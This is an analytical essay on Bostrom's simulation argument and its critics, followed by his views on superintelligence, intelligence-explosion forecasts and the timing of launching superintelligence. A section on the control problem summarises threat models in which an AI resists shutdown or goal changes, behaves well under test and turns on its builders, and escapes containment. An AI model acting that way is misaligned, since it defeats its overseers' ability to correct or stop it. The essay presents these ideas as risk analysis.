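Weatherson (2003) disputes even the bland principle, arguing in *Are You a Sim?* that no version of it is both true and strong enough for Bostrom's purposes. The paper's central example is Rat, a perfectly rational person who knows that more than 90% of people like her are simulated. Last night she stubbed her toe while drinking vodka, watching baseball, listening to bootleg recordings in her rocking chair and thinking about the simulation argument. She is almost certainly the only human who has had an evening like that.

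Weatherson then defines a "suman" as either a human who has had such an evening or a simulated person who hasn't. Since hardly anyone has had one, the sumans include nearly all the simulated people and very few humans, so they also make up about 90% of the total. Rat doesn't know whether she is a suman, and the principle seems to imply that she should be about 90% confident that she is. But she knows she had such an evening, so she is a suman only if she is human. The principle therefore implies that she should be 90% confident that she is human, which contradicts the 90% confidence it gave her that she is simulated.

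Weatherson argues that no formal rule can exclude "suman" from the principle as an artificial category while keeping "human" as a natural one, because one can define "human" in terms of "suman" just as easily as the other way round. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point about the made-up colour "grue". It applies to green things examined before some future date and to blue things otherwise, so every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue.

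The most promising reading applies the principle only to the credences Rat should have before she takes her own experiences into account. Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, notes that Bostrom accepts this restriction. The restriction removes the contradiction, provided that simulated people and humans have such evenings at the same rate. Rat then starts with a 90% credence that she is simulated and a 90% credence that she is a suman. Her evening is equally likely whether or not she is simulated, so her credence that she is simulated stays at 90%. But the evening is about 81 times less likely if she is a suman than if she isn't, because the only sumans who have such evenings are the few human ones. Her credence that she is a suman therefore falls to about 10%, which is consistent with a 90% credence that she is simulated.

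The remaining dispute is whether Rat's evidence is neutral about being simulated. Weatherson points out that having no reason to think an experience more likely for humans is different from having a reason to think it equally likely for simulated people. Pieces of evidence can also be neutral individually but not together. For example, if you toss a fair coin twice, you can't tell from either result alone whether the two match, but you can from both. Ancestor simulations make these worries less pressing, because they replay human history in detail and so should contain odd evenings at about the usual rate.

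A deeper worry is that evidence may consist of more than experience. According to externalists such as Timothy Williamson, someone who sees a dagger has different evidence from someone who hallucinates one, even if the two can't tell their situations apart. On this view, a human who sees a dagger may have evidence that no simulated person has. W. V. O. Quine held that our evidence is the stimulation of our sense organs. If he is right, a simulated person, who has no eyes, lacks the visual evidence that a human has.

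Bostrom (2005), in *The simulation argument*, replied to the points about externalism and grue-like categories, and distinguished his argument from the old brain-in-a-vat puzzle. According to the FAQ, someone posing that puzzle starts from doubt and demands a reason to stop doubting, whereas Bostrom starts by accepting what we believe about the world and argues that some of those beliefs, including those about future computers, give us reason to revise others.

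The series of cases is also a problem for the externalist. If everyone is simulated, nobody has the special evidence. If one person in a million is not simulated, the externalist says this person may be confident of being human. The other 999,999 feel just as entitled to that confidence, and all of them are wrong. Externalism may be correct about who has the better evidence, but nobody can use it to find out which group they are in.

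Weatherson's blog post *Philosophy in the Newspapers* (2004) calls the paper a refutation, but the paper's conclusion is only that Rat breaks no rule of reasoning if she is confident of being human, not that she should be confident. By contrast, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2023) argues directly that one is much more likely to be simulated than not, a conclusion Bostrom leaves as one of three alternatives.

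### Birch: trusting physics but not hands

Birch thinks Bostrom is selective about which evidence he doubts. Bostrom relies on scientific evidence about the physical limits of computers to show that mature civilizations could run vast numbers of simulations. But he has to assume that we have no good evidence of being flesh and blood, such as evidence that we have two real hands, to apply the indifference principle. We surely know at least as much about our hands as about the limits of computation. So if Bostrom accepts the evidence about physics, he should also accept the evidence about hands, and then the principle doesn't apply. If he rejects both, he has no basis for his estimates of computing power.

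Bostrom replies that if we are simulated, simulations are evidently possible. Birch objects that our being simulated would show only that at least one simulation exists, not that most people live in one. Our simulators might need a computer the size of a galaxy to simulate a single person. So we can conclude only that either we are simulated or one of the three original alternatives is true, and Birch denies that this sets any minimum probability we should give to being simulated.

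Birch changes the DNA example to show why. You hear that 60% of people carry the sequence, but you learn that only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. If you have no reason to think you are a non-carrier, you have no reason to believe the 60% figure. If you do have such a reason, it bears directly on whether you carry the sequence, and you should rely on that reason instead of indifference. He concludes that your credence in being a carrier need not be as high as 60%.

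Some arithmetic suggests that this is too quick. Suppose you began by thinking that the true share was equally likely to be 60% or 10%:

| | True share 60% | True share 10% |
|---|---|---|
| You carry the sequence | 30% | 5% |
| You don't | 20% | 45% |

Learning that, if you are not a carrier, the share is 60% rules out only the bottom right case. You are a carrier in 35 of the remaining 55 percentage points, so your credence that you are one should be about 64%. The result can't fall below 60%, whatever other shares you considered possible, because the information eliminates only cases in which you are not a carrier.

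Birch's point still holds in a different form. Hearing "60%" may be further evidence about whether you are a carrier, depending on what carriers usually hear. If they hear that figure only half the time, whatever the true share, your credence that you are a carrier falls to about 47%. Similarly, physics that seems to allow powerful computers is evidence that we are not simulated if simulators usually show people something else.

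Birch allows that doubting only one's own location could be reasonable if simulated people and real ones had equally reliable evidence about the limits of computation. He sees no reason to expect this, since simulators could easily mislead the people they create. They wouldn't even have to build powerful virtual computers, because they could just give one observer the impression that such computers were possible. Ancestor simulations are the most favourable case for Bostrom, since they would probably copy the simulators' own physics. Birch's condition is roughly met if most simulations are of this kind, but not if most are fantasies with invented laws.

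### If you are Elon Musk

The indifference principle gives everyone the same credence in being simulated only if nobody has special information. Fridman brings up Elon Musk, who has done a lot to popularize the simulation hypothesis, and Bostrom suggests that Musk has an additional reason to take it seriously. Some simulations might include only a few people, and simulators would probably choose unusual or influential ones. Bostrom says that Donald Trump and Bill Gates might wonder about this too. Fridman imagines the probability of being simulated rising along a scale from a farmer in Peru to Musk. In his FAQ, Bostrom makes the same suggestion but calls the reasoning behind it "murky".

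In the 2003 paper, Bostrom was more skeptical of small simulations. He considered "me-simulations", which contain one conscious person surrounded by "shadow-people" simulated only well enough to fool that person. An ancestor simulation contains about 100 billion people, so most simulated people would live in me-simulations only if these outnumbered ancestor simulations by about 100 billion to one.

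That ratio is for people in general, but Musk's is very different. An ancestor simulation and a me-simulation of his life each contain only one Musk, so one me-simulation of him per ancestor simulation is enough to put half of all simulated Musks in small simulations. Suppose there is one real history, one ancestor simulation and 98 me-simulations of Musk. Then 99 of the 100 people with Musk's experiences are simulated, compared with one of the two people with the farmer's experiences. But if there are a million ancestor simulations, Musk and the farmer should both be more than 99.999% confident that they are simulated, and the 98 me-simulations make almost no difference. Fame matters only if ancestor simulations are rare, for instance because mature civilizations refuse to replay all of history but still enjoy simulating celebrities.

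## Superintelligence, existential risk and a good future

Fridman turns to superintelligence late in the conversation. Bostrom doesn't like to get stuck on definitions, but he describes intelligence as some combination of solving complex problems, learning from experience, planning and reasoning. A superintelligence wouldn't need a body, because even typing text on a screen would give it ample influence over the world.

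Bostrom wants to talk about the benefits before the dangers. He wrote *Superintelligence* because he thought people were neglecting what would happen if AI succeeded, and in particular what could go wrong. Several research groups have taken up the problem since 2014, so he thinks it is time to bring the benefits back into the discussion. When Fridman suggests that the public now hears too little about them, Bostrom says only "Possibly". He finds it hard to think of any major problem that a friendly superintelligence couldn't help with, apart from some conflicts between people that better technology doesn't resolve.

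### How fast, and how far?

An intelligence explosion is a period of extremely rapid AI progress at around the human level of ability. The usual explanation is that AI systems that can do AI research help build better systems, which then do the research faster. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Bostrom says that some kind of intelligence explosion is fairly likely, and that he probably thinks it's more likely than the average AI researcher does. He doesn't know how fast it would be, and it isn't clear whether "explosion" means only an overnight change or could also mean one that takes a few years.

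Bostrom thinks it very unlikely that progress would stop at or near human ability. His strongest evidence is about speed, since known designs would allow a computer perhaps a million times faster than a brain. He has no watertight argument that machines could also think better, but he doubts that Einstein differed from ordinary people only in speed. An ordinary person would have needed perhaps millions of years to discover general relativity, not just 20% longer. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) adds the example of the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never having beaten even the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest.

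By late 2026 there was much better evidence about speed. METR, which tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a system can complete with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. That length was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate continued for another year, the length would grow about tenfold. An intelligence explosion would show up as doubling times that kept shrinking, so steady doubling is not yet an explosion. The tasks also mostly involve software and have checkable answers, so progress on them may not carry over to every part of research.

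Forecasters still disagree widely. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Bostrom's 2020 claims are compatible with either forecast because he gave no dates.

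### The control problem

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks how the people who build such a system could make sure it does what they want. He argues that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, not necessarily a good one. Whatever its goal, it would usually have reasons to acquire resources and to stop anyone from switching it off or changing that goal. It might also behave well while it was weak and turn against its builders once they could no longer stop it, so good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence that it was safe. Builders can try to limit what the system can do, for example by cutting it off from the outside world, or try to shape its goals. But a system cleverer than its builders may find a way around the limits, and goals are hard to specify. For example, a machine with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their faces into grins. Bostrom (2003)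 had already made the central point in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that a superintelligence might become unstoppably powerful and its designers therefore need to give it human-friendly motivations.

The episode covers almost none of this. Fridman says that creating something able to outsmart us feels like losing control. Bostrom answers that this is "not a given", because many people are working on ways to keep more capable systems in the service of human values. Fridman then explains that he meant losing our place as the cleverest things on Earth, and they discuss that instead. Bostrom doesn't expect that loss to matter much, because the scientific community already knows far more than any of its members and people accept this without feeling diminished.

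"Not a given" is a weak claim, because even someone who thought loss of control was 90% likely could agree with it. Bensinger and colleagues, who work at or with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also think AI can surpass human ability, but they expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. The episode contains no argument that would settle which view is closer to the truth.

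### Why delay might be worth ten million years

Existential risk comes up mainly after the conversation, when Fridman reads a passage from Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* without naming the source. In it, Bostrom rejects trial and error as a way of dealing with such risks, because nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone. He argues that people therefore have to anticipate new kinds of threats and accept the moral and economic costs of preventing them.

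Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates how long a delay in settling space would be worth accepting to reduce the risk of extinction. Every year of delay wastes an enormous amount of potential, because stars are burning energy that could support vast numbers of happy lives. But galaxies last for billions of years. If the usable future is a billion years long, a delay of ten million years wastes about 1% of it, while extinction loses all of it. Lowering the probability of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of roughly ten million years.

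This is the impersonal view, on which possible future people count as well as existing ones. On a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, even a century's delay would be a disaster, because nearly all of them would die before it ended. Bostrom recognised in the 2003 paper that people who hold this view have much more reason to care about speed.

### The case for launching sooner

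Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what the person-affecting view implies. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people already die every day. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If a launch succeeded, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it failed, everyone would die at once. With a probability x of failure, launching immediately raises life expectancy if

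(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would rise to 67%.

This calculation considers only launching now or never. If safety research keeps reducing the risk, waiting may be better than either. Suppose the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year, at a continuous rate r. Existing people die at a rate m₀ = 1/40 a year before a launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. Life expectancy is then highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

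(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Above that level, another year of research saves more expected life than ordinary deaths take away. Below it, the deaths cost more. The formula gives these waiting times:

| Yearly cut in risk | Launch once risk falls to | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years | none |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 8 months |
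| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |

Very slow progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. The longest waits are in between.

The formula makes delay look worse than it is by assuming a constant death rate of 1/40, so that 2.5% of people die each year, starting now. That rate gives the right average lifespan, but the actual 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, because most people are not yet old. With the 0.75% rate, the wait in the 10% row, starting from a 50% risk, grows from about nine years to about twenty. In practice it would be slightly shorter, since the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age. The 97% limit doesn't change, because it depends only on average life expectancy.

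Bostrom adds that giving less weight to years in the distant future generally favours a longer wait before launch, though it can favour a shorter one if life after a launch would be much better than life now. People may also value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth, which favours more caution. He also argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

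Bostrom's practical advice comes mostly from a model in which the speed of safety progress changes over time. Before anyone has a system ready to launch, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the real system, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research, so Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to get the system ready quickly and then wait a few months or years before launching it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the developers can also test the system during the pause, they should launch sooner if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, rather than fix the length of the pause in advance.

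A pause could go wrong in many ways, such as by coming too early, pushing the work into secret or military projects, or turning into a permanent ban. Bostrom prefers a pause in which a leading developer uses its lead to work on safety, because it ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he says the leaders are only a few months ahead, so the pause might be shorter than would be best according to his models. According to Shortform's *#2525*, a summary of a later conversation with Joe Rogan, Bostrom thinks a brief slowdown just before superintelligence could greatly improve safety, but doubts that companies and countries under competitive pressure would slow down voluntarily.

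### Whose lives, and whose decision?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström says that Bostrom has influenced him greatly, but he finds the paper reckless. He objects that it leaves out the future generations who were central to Bostrom's earlier work. He also thinks that it replaces what people want with a calculation of their well-being. He suspects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of everyone dying in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom does consider people's concern for others, and argues that wishes to protect grandchildren and wishes to save grandparents roughly cancel out, but he counts only relatives who are already alive.

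The result depends heavily on the moral view. In the 10% row of the table, the person-affecting calculation favours launching at a risk of about 19%, although one more year of research would reduce that risk by nearly two percentage points. By the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste*, that reduction would justify a delay of almost twenty million years. Even on the impersonal view, waiting indefinitely isn't safe, because something else might destroy civilization first. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs that background danger against the risk of a launch, and finds that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors who want to survive should accept more.

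Other critics point out that the simple calculation gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies as for the certain death of 97% of people. In both cases, an average of 3% of people live another 1,400 years, which works out to 42 years per person across the whole population, more than 40. Most people would find a plan to kill 97% of humanity monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse, because the plan would leave survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replies that a formula for life expectancy doesn't show which risks are acceptable, and that killing people chosen by lot may be wrong for reasons that don't apply to allowing a technology to develop. Both replies are fair, but they also limit how much anyone should conclude from the 97% figure.

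Bostrom says he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated view, so its implications are worth working out. He adds that governments already behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live. Most government budgets fit that description, but few voters would be indifferent to human extinction, even if everyone alive could first live out a happy life.

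Häggström also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence, and he is shocked that the paper never mentions this. Bostrom has answered similar criticism by saying that one can work out what a choice would do for people without deciding who should make it, just as a patient can use a doctor's analysis and still have the final say. But a patient can refuse surgery, while someone who opposes a launch faces the same risk as everyone else. The comparison with surgery therefore helps us judge whether a launch is worth the risk, but not who should make that decision.

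Better medicine could reduce the conflict between the two moral views. Bostrom calculates that if the rate of age-related decline were to drop by 90% within five years, postponing superintelligence by 50 years would harm existing people less than a ten-year wait does now. Critics say he should have estimated how likely such advances are without superintelligence, instead of treating them as a side case. That likelihood matters because the argument for haste depends on most people alive today having no other way to avoid dying of old age.

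### What would be worth having?

If superintelligence were launched successfully, people would still have to decide what kind of life they wanted. Nozick's experience machine, which Bostrom and Fridman discuss earlier in the episode, is one way to approach the question. In the machine, you could spend the rest of your life as a great artist or a great lover, as far as you could tell. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and concluded that we value more than our experiences. Bostrom suggests that we might also want our actions to affect other people and the world. If you gave someone flowers in the machine, nobody would actually be happy to get them, and nothing you did would affect history. The machine becomes more attractive if other people can join you in it and your actions have consequences outside.

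But people may also refuse because they are attached to the life they have. To separate the two explanations, Bostrom reverses the choice. Suppose Fridman's life so far has been a dream in the tank, and he is really a peanut farmer in Peru. Would he leave his podcast and his research for the real farm? Bostrom thinks many people would stay with the life they know, because they care more about continuing their projects and relationships than about whether they are in the tank. Fridman says he would happily go to Peru, but he mistakenly thought the farm was the virtual life.

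The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tried a similar reversal on students in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He asked them to imagine learning that they were in an experience machine by mistake and could return to reality. 46% chose to stay when told nothing about their real lives, 87% when told they would return to a maximum-security prison, and 50% when told they would return as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. If people cared about reality above all, far more of them should have left. But attachment to the present can't be the whole explanation either, because about half were willing to give up everything familiar when they weren't returning to prison.

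The same attachment may distort our judgements about a distant future. Bostrom's 2024 book *Deep Utopia* considers a world in which machines do everything better than people, and argues that human life could still have meaning. Häggström suspects that most readers will react to its scenarios with "yuck". It would be fairer to also consider whether people who grew up in that world would want to swap it for ours, with its illness and compulsory work.

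Bostrom tells Fridman that such a future would require us to rethink our values from first principles. He distinguishes happiness from meaning. Watching television repeats while eating junk food can be pleasant without seeming meaningful, and people can find meaning in a hard sacrifice for others that they don't enjoy. He hopes that with far greater resources we wouldn't have to choose a single value. A future of pure pleasure might score very well by one standard but get nothing for beauty or achievement. Bostrom would rather look for a future that achieves perhaps 98% of the best possible result by several standards at once, and only then argue about the remainder.

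Different values are easiest to satisfy together when they need limited resources. Giving everyone on Earth a long life with friends, art and wilderness would take a tiny share of what a civilization spread across many stars could use. It is much harder to satisfy two groups that each want to fill as much of the universe as possible with different things, because an even split gives each only half. Bostrom accepts that some values are exactly opposed, but thinks many conflict only because our present options are so narrow.

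*Deep Utopia* examines what might be left for people to do. Losing paid work is the smaller problem, since people could fill their time with hobbies, exercise and raising children. But a pill might keep them fitter than exercise, and a machine might be better at looking after their children. Bostrom's answer is partly pleasure and rich experience, and partly purposes that people create for themselves. Golf is an example, because having a machine put the ball in the hole wouldn't count as playing. Other purposes could come from traditions, or from friends who want you in particular to do something for them.
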